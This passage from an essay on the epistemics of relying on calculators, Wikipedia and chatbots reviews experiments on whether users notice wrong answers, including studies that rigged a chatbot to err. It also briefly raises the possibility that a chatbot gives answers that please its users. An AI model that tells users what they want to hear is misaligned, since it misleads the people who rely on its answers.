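5. Neither the source nor its maker gains from one answer over another. If they did, errors might lean in the maker's favour.
6. Users learned the skill at school before handing it over. A test without the device shows how much of it they have.

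An ordinary calculator plainly meets the first, second and fifth conditions. On the third, the Open University's *Rounding and estimation* says that calculators give the correct result for whatever the user enters, so any errors are the user's. These errors can still be serious. The review *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* describes a study in which students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones, such as setting up the wrong calculation, although a replication found no significant differences. The evidence on schooling and on checking is less reassuring.

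### Learning arithmetic with a calculator

Critics of calculators in schools fear that pupils who use them will never learn to calculate. The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up* quotes a 2008 warning from the US National Mathematics Advisory Panel that the more calculators keep arithmetic from becoming automatic, the less fluent pupils will become.

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) and Aimee Ellington (2003) tested this fear with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF Maths Evidence Review*, Hembree and Dessart found that pupils taught with calculators scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than other pupils on calculation tests taken without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical pupil taught with calculators did better than about 55 percent of the others. Ellington found almost no difference (−0.02).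 When pupils could also use calculators in the test, the advantage was 0.64 standard deviations in the first analysis and 0.32 in the second.

The main exception was Grade 4, where pupils are nine or ten years old. In seven studies of that grade, pupils taught with calculators scored 0.15 standard deviations lower than pupils taught without them when neither group could use one on the test. An international comparison from 2007 found that pupils of about the same age did worse in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use, but that pupils four years older did better in such countries. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the exception in the meta-analysis.

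These results are about calculators that teachers added to ordinary lessons, so they don't show what would happen if calculators replaced that instruction. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, the dissertation behind the first analysis, attributes the improvement to using calculators "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". Most of the studies in Ellington's analysis tested pupils immediately after the teaching, and too few tested them again later to show whether the skill lasted. Neither analysis can therefore show how twenty years of using a calculator as an adult affects a person's arithmetic.

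Teachers have disagreed about whether children must learn arithmetic by hand before they use calculators. The British Department for Education's announcement *Use of calculators in primary schools to be reviewed* noted that most of the top schools that inspectors had examined introduced calculators only at the very end of primary school. In a 1999 publication of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, however, Ralston argued for abolishing pencil-and-paper arithmetic in elementary schools.

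An English project called Calculator-Aware Number gave pupils calculators throughout primary school, but teachers also taught them methods of mental calculation and expected them to decide responsibly when to use the device. In a follow-up study, these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent and used calculators less often than a comparison group. The sixth condition is therefore too strict. Pupils do not have to master the skill before using a calculator, as long as someone teaches them the skill and how to judge when the calculator is worth using.

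### Calculators programmed to be wrong

Estimating an answer takes a few seconds, so the fourth condition seems easy to meet. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether college students would notice a calculator's errors. They told the students the study was a trial of a tutoring program, and gave them six problems and an on-screen calculator. For half of the 240 students in the first study, the calculator added 15 percent to the correct answer on the third and fifth problems. In a second study, with 120 students at another university, it added 120 percent. The researchers also included two problems on which the calculator's answer broke a basic rule, such as a negative product for two negative numbers.

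LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious of the calculator if they retyped the whole problem or entered the right answer instead of the calculator's wrong one. Students with a normal calculator almost never retyped these problems, so retyping was a fair sign of doubt.

| Problem | Right answer | Answer displayed | Calculator users who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
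| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

At the end of the first study, only 4 of the 120 students with a faulty calculator said they had suspected it. In the second study, 47 of 120 did.

In every study, students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious. They used the calculator just as often as the others, so counting how often students used it would not have revealed this difference. Concrete wording also helped once the errors were large. Half the students in the second study were given the subtraction as a question about the age of a grandmother born in 1942, and 114 is an absurd age for her in 1994. The other half saw only the two numbers. When LaCour and colleagues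 compared the studies, the larger error made no significant difference without the concrete wording.

The researchers hoped that making students wait four seconds for each answer would prompt some mental arithmetic, but the delay did not help. In a third study, 122 students could win a $5 gift card if they scored in the top 15 percent. They did better on the numeracy questions than earlier students had, but they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator. A small chance of winning $5 is a weak incentive, and The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you* suggests that the same people might check more carefully when filling in a tax form.

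The second study also included a problem on which the calculator worked properly. Only 7 of 120 students correctly simplified −5.25². The rule is to square the number first and then apply the minus sign, which gives about −27.56. Most students entered the positive number instead, although the calculator had correctly multiplied what they typed. This is the kind of error the third condition describes, and the students were no better at catching it.

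An older experiment suggests that making an estimate is not enough either. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) describes a 1980 study in which Robert Reys and colleagues asked good estimators to check their estimates on a rigged calculator. The estimators usually accepted the wrong answer and assumed that their own estimate was at fault.

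### Why weak checking does so little harm

Those estimators were probably being reasonable. Suppose a person makes a mistake in one mental subtraction in 50, and a calculator's circuits fail once in a million sums. When the two disagree, the odds are about 20,000 to 1 that the person is wrong. A mistyped number is also far more likely than a broken calculator, so it makes sense to retype the sum when the answer looks strange. In LaCour and colleagues' experiments, the device itself was faulty, so retyping gave the same wrong answer and only a check by other means could have exposed the fault.

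This excuse doesn't cover someone who understands that half of 0.9 must be less than 0.9, because they can be certain that 3.45 is wrong however reliable the calculator has been. It also doesn't seem to fit most of the students in the first study, who neither retyped the sum nor corrected the answer. They seem more likely to have missed the error than to have deliberately deferred to the calculator.

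The number of wrong answers that a user accepts depends on how often the source is wrong as well as on how often the user notices:

Wrong answers accepted = number of answers × error rate × share of errors that go unnoticed

If a calculator fails once in a million sums, a user who notices 21 percent of its errors will accept less than one wrong answer per million sums. The seven chatbots that Innovating for the Public Good tested on voting logistics were wrong or out of date about 14 percent of the time. A user who, like the students, noticed 21 percent of errors would accept about 110 wrong answers for every 1,000 questions. If she noticed 61 percent, as the students did with the 114-year-old grandmother, she would accept about 55. To be as safe as the calculator user, she would have to miss fewer than one in 100,000 of the chatbot's wrong answers. People may well be warier of chatbots than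 of calculators, but no plausible amount of wariness could make up the difference.

So dependence on calculators is harmless mainly because calculators are almost never wrong. The students had learned subtraction at school and could have estimated the answers, but most of them still accepted the calculator's wrong answers. Like the pharmacist who no longer notices her AI tool's mistakes, they can't reliably tell when to stop relying on the device, though calculator users will almost never need to.

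The second condition helps protect even users who would not notice an error themselves. If an update to a phone's calculator made it divide 6,766 by 12 wrongly, everyone who entered that calculation would get the same wrong answer. Suppose each user had only a 7 percent chance of noticing, the lowest rate in the table, and they noticed independently. The chance that at least one of 100 users would notice is more than 99.9 percent, and one good report could be enough to get the fault fixed for everyone. Chatbot users word their questions differently and may get different answers even when they use the same words. An error that one user catches may therefore never appear for anyone else, and fixing it may not fix the errors that other users see.

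### How an AI answer compares

Whether an AI answer meets these conditions depends mostly on the task. The table compares four tasks that someone might give a general chatbot. In the first, the chatbot writes and runs a short program to do a sum. In the second, it writes a proof that a separate program checks.

| Condition | Sum done by a program | Computer-checked proof | Safety of two medicines | Advice on a contested question |
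|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, known domain | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Same output for same input | Holds for the sum | Holds for the checker | Fails | Fails |
| Errors mostly the user's | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Fails | Often impossible to tell |
| Cheap checks | Holds | Holds | Partly holds | Fails |
| No interest in the result | Holds | Holds | Mostly holds | Depends on the question |
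| Skill taught at school | Holds | Fails for most people | Fails for most people | Partly holds |

Using a chatbot for arithmetic is similar to using a calculator because the chatbot writes a program that does the calculating. Unlike a calculator, the chatbot can misread the question and write a program for the wrong sum, but the user can check the answer by repeating the sum on her phone.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a mathematician who uses it does not have to trust the AI model that wrote the proof. She does have to check that the theorem, as written in the checker's language, is the one she meant to prove. Getting that wrong is like typing the wrong sum into a calculator. Few people could follow such a proof themselves, so this case fails the sixth condition. That hardly weakens their grounds for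 believing the result, because schooling matters less when something other than the user's own skill catches the errors.

The woman who asks about her tablets is in a much worse position. A general chatbot answers questions on almost anything, so it fails the first condition. It can be wrong even when her question is clear, and she can also cause an error by leaving out an important fact. The chatbot may change its answer if she asks again. Contradictory answers would warn her that at least one is wrong, a warning the rigged calculator never gave, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong. A specialised drug interaction checker would do better on the first two conditions.

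She can check the answer fairly easily by reading the leaflet or asking a pharmacist, but she cannot estimate it herself. Math for Love's *QAMA* describes a calculator that withholds each result until the user enters a reasonable estimate. A chatbot could ask for the user's guess in the same way, and this might keep her thinking if she knew the subject. But a guess about a drug interaction from someone who has never studied pharmacology would give her nothing to compare the answer with.

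Asking a chatbot a contested question is least like using a calculator. Suppose someone asks whether her town should close its centre to cars. Part of the answer is factual, such as what happened to shops in towns that tried it, and she can look some of that up. The rest depends on how much weight to give to clean air, trade and convenience, and no second device can confirm that the chatbot has weighed them correctly. The fifth condition may also fail, if the chatbot's maker has a stake in the outcome or profits from answers that please its users. She has one advantage over the woman with the tablets, since most adults have some practice in weighing such arguments. She can judge the chatbot's reasons one by one and ignore its recommendation.

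## What reliance on encyclopedias and Wikipedia shows

An encyclopedia has more in common with a chatbot than a calculator does. It covers almost every subject, explains things in prose, and contains mistakes that a reader cannot catch with a quick estimate. People have still relied on encyclopedias for generations, mostly without checking them. Readers have different grounds for relying on traditional encyclopedias than for relying on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

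### How each kind of encyclopedia earns reliance

A traditional encyclopedia has a publisher that is responsible for everything in it. According to Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006), scholars write and advise on the company's articles, editors check the facts, and staff investigate any error a reader reports. Britannica's contributors have included more than 110 Nobel laureates. The company claims a reputation for scholarship and careful editing, though not for perfection. Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, points out that general encyclopedias rarely name the author of each entry, so readers must be trusting the process rather than the writer.

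Nobody officially vouches for a Wikipedia article, and many of its contributors are anonymous. Fallis notes that Wikipedia also lacks a safeguard that other mass collaborations have. Faulty code in the Linux operating system will fail when someone runs it, but a false sentence can stay in an encyclopedia indefinitely. Wikipedia's policies partly make up for this. Contributors must support any claim that others might challenge with a reputable published source, and must leave out their own original research. Each article has a page history, which preserves every earlier version, and a talk page, where editors argue about what the article should say. Administrators can also lock an article, as they did after the comedian Stephen Colbert encouraged his viewers to write that the number of African elephants had tripled.

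### Errors in Wikipedia and Britannica

In December 2005 the science journal Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. Its news staff chose 50 scientific subjects and sent each pair of entries to an expert on the subject, without saying which entry came from which encyclopedia. They got 42 usable reviews and counted the factual errors, omissions and misleading statements the reviewers found.

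| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Serious errors, such as misinterpreted concepts | 4 | 4 |
| Mean number of errors per entry | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Magnus (2009) calculated the last two rows from Nature's data in *On Trusting Wikipedia*. The standard deviation shows how widely the number of errors per entry varied around the mean. More Wikipedia entries than Britannica entries had no errors, but two Wikipedia entries had more errors than Britannica's worst. The average is therefore a less reliable guide to the accuracy of any particular article in Wikipedia than in Britannica.

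Britannica demanded a retraction. It complained that some of the texts came from its yearbook or its student encyclopedia, and that one reviewer had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. Another reviewer received passages from two articles joined into one. Nature's staff had also accepted the errors reviewers reported without checking them. For instance, one reviewer objected to the spelling "Crotone" for an Italian town, though that is the preferred spelling.

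Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had set out to compare the two websites' content and had used excerpts from both. It also argued that reviewers who did not know an entry's source would make as many mistakes about one encyclopedia as the other. In a longer reply, Nature conceded that the joined passages might have confused its reviewer.

The reply about reviewers is convincing, but it doesn't cover the choice of excerpts, because the staff who made them knew which encyclopedia each came from. Still, Britannica disputed fewer than half of its 123 errors, so even if it was right every time, at least 62 remained. Wikipedia would then have had at most 2.6 times as many, assuming all 162 of its own errors were real.

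The comparison covered only science, and it is now 21 years old. Fallis cites small studies of Wikipedia's entries on philosophers and on medical topics that found no outright errors but significant omissions. An omission can do as much harm as an error, for example if an article on a painkiller leaves out an interaction.

More recent research has used AI to look for errors across the whole encyclopedia. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors produce, describes CLAIRE, a system that searches for conflicting statements and presents them to a person to judge. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3 percent of the factual claims in English Wikipedia contradict another claim there. At least one claim in each contradictory pair must be wrong, but the method cannot find a false claim that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

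### How few readers follow the references

Wikipedia's readers can check claims against its references, but they rarely do. For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers of English Wikipedia used references during four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29 percent of page views. The rate was 0.56 percent on computers and 0.13 percent on phones. The articles cited 24 million web addresses, and 93 percent of those got no clicks that month.

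Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly follow references when the article doesn't contain what they want to know, so many of the clicks were probably not checks either. In a comparison of otherwise similar articles, readers clicked on references in 0.68 percent of views of short articles and 0.27 percent of views of long ones. They also clicked on references more often in articles of lower quality. Some readers will have checked claims in ways the logs missed, such as a separate web search. On computers, readers held the cursor over a footnote to see its source in 1.4 percent of views.

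At the average rate, an article with 300 views a month would get about one click a month across all its references. Around 83 percent of the articles that anyone opened had fewer views than that. Nearly every reader therefore depends on checks that someone else has made. Hardwig argued that such dependence can be rational. But it works only if enough people check and their corrections reach everyone else. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone who edited Wikipedia during the study, so these figures leave out the people who do most of the checking.

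Magnus tested how well Wikipedia's editors catch errors by adding false statements to the biographies of philosophers and removing any that survived for 48 hours. Editors corrected or flagged 10 of the 28 he counted. He spread the statements out because an editor who catches one falsehood often checks the same person's other changes. In an earlier test, Alex Halavais had added 13 false claims from a single account, and editors deleted them all within three hours. Magnus repeated his test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and got similar results.

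The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008) reports that when editors responded in the first test, their median response time was 2 hours and 15 minutes. But almost two thirds of the false statements were still there after two days. This suggests that editors catch many errors by watching recent changes, and that an error they miss at first may last much longer.

Errors that begin outside Wikipedia are even harder to catch in this way. A journal may retract a paper years after an editor has cited it, and the page doesn't change to show it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) identified 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Editors had added about half of them before the retraction, and another fifth afterwards without any warning to readers. These problematic citations lasted a median of 3.68 years. The woman with the painkiller could easily read a sentence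 that rests on a retracted drug trial, with a footnote that makes it look well supported.

### Fallis and Magnus on believing Wikipedia

Fallis defends reliance on Wikipedia by its consequences. He asks whether people gain more knowledge because Wikipedia exists, which means comparing it with what they would otherwise use. For most people, the alternative is whatever free websites a search engine finds, not Britannica, and fewer people check those sites. He also argues that Wikipedia's benefits can outweigh a somewhat higher rate of error. It contains far more information than Britannica, is quicker to consult and update, and reaches more people. He still advises people to check elsewhere before making a decision about medical treatment.

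He adds that a source can be more dangerous if people trust it too much. Readers generally know that Wikipedia may be wrong, but they may take an error in Britannica as fact. A fairly unreliable source can still be useful to someone who trusts it only as much as it deserves.

Magnus accepts that people will keep using Wikipedia and asks how a reader should decide whether to believe a particular claim in it. He describes five ways people judge what they read online and argues that Wikipedia interferes with all of them.

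People often believe a claim because of the authority of its source, but Wikipedia's articles vary too much for that. Magnus compares them to "claims made in New York" as opposed to claims in the New York Times. A style that suits the subject can also be a sign that the writer knows it, but someone who knows nothing about physics may have tidied the prose of a Wikipedia physics article without checking the facts. Readers can test a source on the parts of a subject they already know, which Magnus calls calibration. But other readers tend to know the same parts and will have corrected them on Wikipedia, so those parts may be much more accurate than the rest. Comparing several sources, or sampling, is less useful when many websites have copied from Wikipedia.

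The remaining way to check a claim is to ask whether it is plausible. Magnus imagines people whose sense of plausibility leads them to accept every true claim and reject 95 percent of false ones. Suppose contributors add 1,000 claims, 900 of them false, and editors with this sense remove whatever looks wrong. The 100 true claims survive along with 45 false ones, so 31 percent of what remains is false. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims had been false, 5 would survive among 900 true ones, and less than 1 percent of the remainder would be false. A reader sees only the surviving claims, which all look plausible in both cases, so she cannot tell which case she is in.

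Fallis had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. He says that removing implausible claims protects the readers who would have believed them, that spelling mistakes were never a good sign of inaccuracy, and that people can easily recognise a word-for-word copy of a Wikipedia article. He also says that page histories and talk pages give interested readers more information for judging an article than Britannica does. Magnus answers that a website that copied an article a year ago may no longer match it closely enough for anyone to notice. He adds that readers will not detect a popular myth from a page history, because the edits that refine a myth look much like the edits that improve a good article.

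Fallis and Magnus can both be right. Fallis gives good reasons to think that people are better off with Wikipedia than without it, and so to give its articles some credence by default. Magnus shows that readers can rarely judge more accurately how far to trust an article just by examining it closely. For that they have to check the references, the edit history or an independent source, and the click data suggest that they seldom use the references.

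### The same five ways applied to chatbots

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus applies his list to chatbots and finds that only one part of it clearly still works, which is rejecting absurd answers as implausible. He asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it named Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as two of the three people the thesis is named after. Anyone can see from the name that this is false. But a plausible answer gives much less reason for belief, because a chatbot may present a guess the same way as a fact.

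He thinks the other ways fail worse with chatbots than with Wikipedia. He argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models only what people write, not whether it is true. It can write like a physicist about any point in physics, whether or not its answer is right. Calibration misleads too. ChatGPT gave a fairly good account of a well-known argument related to the thesis, then a bad account of the thesis itself. As for sampling, asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and someone who will also consult ordinary sources doesn't need a chatbot.

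Some of this is out of date. Magnus used ChatGPT 3.5, and one of his main examples is two lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT invented when it had no access to a legal database. Many current systems can search such sources while they answer. His argument about authority also depends too much on what happens inside the model. A source can earn authority through its record, however it produces its answers, but only for the subjects and version that people have tested.

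Sampling also remains more useful than Magnus allows, since a second model's agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. A chatbot can also tell someone who plans to check elsewhere what to look up, a use Magnus recommended for Wikipedia. Calibration by an individual remains weak, but a tester who asks a chatbot hundreds of questions from across a subject is calibrating with a fairer sample.

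Style is still no guide to whether a chatbot's answer is true. Magnus thinks readers can still judge whether the claim itself is plausible, but this check may become less useful as chatbots improve. If developers train a model until it stops giving absurd answers, its remaining errors will be ones that sound right. The user will then see fewer errors but be no better at finding them, like a reader of a Wikipedia article from which editors have removed everything implausible.

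### A public article and a private answer

The early alarm about Wikipedia mostly faded without anyone having refuted it, and people might get used to chatbots in the same way. Magnus raises this possibility in a blog post, *It took me years to write it* (2023), but he credits the computer scientist Jim Hendler with a qualification. Wikipedia's editors changed its practices to deal with some of the complaints, so people did not simply lower their standards. Several features of Wikipedia make such fixes possible, and most AI answers lack them.

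Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article at a given moment sees the same text. A pharmacist who looks up a painkiller may notice a mistake and fix it, and the woman with the blood-pressure tablets then reads the corrected article without knowing that anyone fixed it. If the woman asks a chatbot instead, the pharmacist never sees the answer and cannot correct a mistake that would be obvious to a pharmacist.

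Wikipedia's revisions are also public, so anyone can compare today's article with last year's. Magnus suggests that people who recommend an article link to both the dated version they read and the current one. A company can change its chatbot between two conversations, and even if it announces a new model, it does not give users a list of the answers that have changed. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has improved in general or the company has fixed only that answer.

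Disagreement is also easier to see on Wikipedia than in a chatbot's answer. Editors can put a warning at the top of an article whose accuracy or neutrality is in dispute, and readers can see what the dispute is about on the talk page. A user can learn from a chatbot that experts disagree, but she cannot look up whether other people have challenged the answer she got.

A correction to a Wikipedia article helps every later reader, but a user who corrects a chatbot normally affects only her own conversations. She may be able to mark the answer as bad, but she will not find out whether anything came of it. If the company retrains the model, however, it may remove a whole class of errors for all its users, whereas a Wikipedia editor fixes one sentence in one language. Other people must then either trust the company's claim that it fixed the errors or test the new version themselves.

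Independent testers, such as those who checked chatbots' answers about voting, are the nearest equivalent to Wikipedia's editors, since a few of them check on behalf of many users. But they see only the answers to their own questions, and they have to persuade the chatbot's maker to correct the errors they find.

### What AI answers do to Wikipedia

Chatbots and search engines draw heavily on Wikipedia, so their users benefit from its editors' work without visiting the site. These users usually don't see the page history, talk page or edit button. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent. Google disputes how referrals were measured. Claessens (2026), in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais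 l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*, reports that Wikipedia may also lose contributors and revenue, and that at the 2026 Wikimania conference the foundation behind Wikipedia presented a strategy for dealing with the losses.

A 5 percent fall in visits would do little harm by itself. Suppose one visit in 1,000 leads someone to correct a particular error. The chance that the error is corrected within a month is then 63 percent for an article with 1,000 visits a month and 61 percent for one with 950. If visits fell by half, from 1,000 to 500, the chance would drop to 39 percent. The editors who watch recent changes would still catch many new errors, because they don't depend on visitors from search engines. Old errors are the greater danger, because they may last until a knowledgeable reader comes across them.

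InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), summarising a Guardian article, reports that editors now also spend time checking large amounts of AI-written text that may contain mistakes.

AI-written encyclopedias could also take readers away from Wikipedia. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, whose articles come from its Grok model. Like Wikipedia, and unlike a chatbot, it shows every reader the same text. But at launch readers could report errors, not correct them. Some of its articles also closely copied Wikipedia's, so agreement between the two versions adds almost no evidence that a claim is true.

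Copying also means that a correction may not reach everyone who saw the error. In 2005 a Wikipedia biography falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months. According to the blog post *The correction runs on a different clock*, the claim stayed on two other websites for three weeks after Wikipedia removed it. A chatbot that learned from an old version of an article could repeat an error for even longer, and Wikipedia's editors couldn't correct the chatbot's answers.

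The cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word "citogenesis" for a worse problem, in which an error gains a citation that appears to support it. Someone adds an unsupported claim to Wikipedia, a journalist repeats it without saying where it came from, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as evidence. A chatbot can take the journalist's place or supply the original error. A reader who follows the citation will find a real article that makes the same claim, and will wrongly conclude that the claim has independent support.

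AI can also help editors find inconsistencies in Wikipedia. Experienced editors found 64.7 percent more of them in the same amount of time when they used an AI tool called CLAIRE, and any corrections they make will reach everyone who reads those articles.

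## Whether users notice when the answer is wrong

The user is usually the only person who sees a chatbot's answer, so she has to notice for herself if it is wrong. Her error sensitivity is the rate at which she accepts right answers minus the rate at which she accepts wrong ones. It is 1 if she accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and 0 if she accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin.

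### Two users of the same chatbot

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. User A accepts all 1,000, while User B accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones.

| Out of 1,000 answers | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 950 | 855 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 40 |
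| Share of accepted answers that are right | 95% | 98.8% |
| Error sensitivity | 0 | 0.70 |

B accepts 40 fewer wrong answers than A but rejects 95 more right ones. B therefore does better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one (95 ÷ 40). So A's habit is better for film trivia, and B's is better for questions about medicines.

Error sensitivity is different from accuracy. A's beliefs are 95 percent accurate only because the chatbot is. If an update cut the chatbot's accuracy to 60 percent, A's would also fall to 60 percent, and A wouldn't notice. If B kept accepting the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, 87 percent of the answers B accepted would still be right. Error sensitivity is also different from confidence. A might be 95 percent sure of every answer, which matches the chatbot's average accuracy before the update,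 but doubt the wrong answers no more than the right ones.

Robert Nozick held that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Ernest Sosa preferred a similar-sounding condition, that the belief could not easily have been false. In one of Sosa's examples, someone drops a rubbish bag down the chute of a tall building and believes it will soon be in the basement. She would still believe this if the bag had snagged on the way down, so she fails Nozick's condition. But bags hardly ever snag, so she meets Sosa's. Calculator users are in much the same position. Many of the students with a rigged calculator accepted its wrong answers, as Nozick's condition forbids, but a normal calculator would almost never give such answers, so beliefs based on one usually meet Sosa's.

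Both conditions depend on the source as well as the person. If the woman's chatbot would have warned her about a dangerous combination, she can meet Nozick's condition even if she believes everything it tells her. Error sensitivity depends only on how she responds to the chatbot's right and wrong answers. It is also an average over many answers, so a high score doesn't guarantee that she would catch any particular mistake. Researchers can estimate it by giving some people a right answer to a question and others a wrong one.

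### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See argued that people's trust in an automated system should match what the system can do, which they called calibration. A well-calibrated user could still misjudge individual pieces of advice, so later researchers have looked at how people respond to each one. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Some older studies measure how often people switch to the AI's answer or how far they move towards it. These measures show how much people relied on AI but not whether they should have, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out.

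In most of the 22 studies, participants made their decisions in several steps, typically answering alone, then seeing the AI's advice and answering again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two measures for this design, which come from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues:

Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

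Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against the AI's wrong advice ÷ cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no questions, the source is right 95 percent of the time, the user is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The user begins wrong and the source is right on 285 questions, and the reverse happens on 35. If she switches to the source's answer on 228 of the 285 and keeps her own on 14 of the 35, her scores are 80 percent and 40 percent.

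These measures use only 320 of the 1,000 questions, because researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first judgment already agrees with the advice (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). This leaves out the 15 questions that she and the source both get wrong, although those are the mistakes she is least likely to discover. Error sensitivity includes them. If she keeps her answer whenever the source agrees with it, she accepts 94 percent of the right answers and 72 percent of the wrong ones, for a score of 0.22. Error sensitivity also doesn't require a first answer, which people often don't have when they ask a chatbot something.

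An overall score for appropriate reliance can improve without people getting better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, not a significant difference. The explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed the advice whether it was right or wrong.

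*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this confusion by separating two kinds of loss. People can lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. User A's mistakes about film trivia are all of the second kind. A cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and since most are right, A does best by accepting them all.

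Measures of this sort can't show why someone accepted an answer. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, observe that one person may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, while another accepts it because of how the interface presents it. These measures give both people the same credit, though only the first has good reasons for accepting that particular answer.

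### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, with a short explanation either way.

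Participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, and earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery each time it was. The table covers only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. Its last column subtracts the second rate from the first.

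| Experiment | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Error sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.13 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.06 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.05 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.08 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.35 |

The negative score is probably not meaningful, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selectively people followed the chatbot. Pay and feedback had a much clearer effect. People who received them rejected wrong answers about twice as often and also followed right answers slightly more, so they had not simply become more suspicious. But the experiment always combined the two, so it cannot show whether pay or feedback caused the improvement.

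Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, those who had it rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those who worked alone. The chatbot group's confidence did not fall significantly when they got more wrong answers. People were more likely to follow the AI's mistakes if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test.

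Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The term goes somewhat beyond what they observed, because they recorded whether people gave the chatbot's answer, not how hard they thought about it. Someone might study a wrong explanation carefully and find it convincing. The chatbot's influence was also much smaller than the 79.8 percent in the table might suggest, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer on their own. In the first experiment, participants who worked alone solved only 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, so its mistakes lowered the share solved by about 14 percentage points. When it was set to be right, they solved 71.0 percent.

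### Giving up on "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments always had to give an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely describe online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered nearly all the questions wrong.

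In the first experiment, some participants could send each question to the model. The next three experiments used recordings of its wrong answers so that technical faults could not affect the results. The last experiment displayed a recorded answer beside every question, whether or not participants asked for it, much as search engines display AI summaries. In the experiments with money at stake, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

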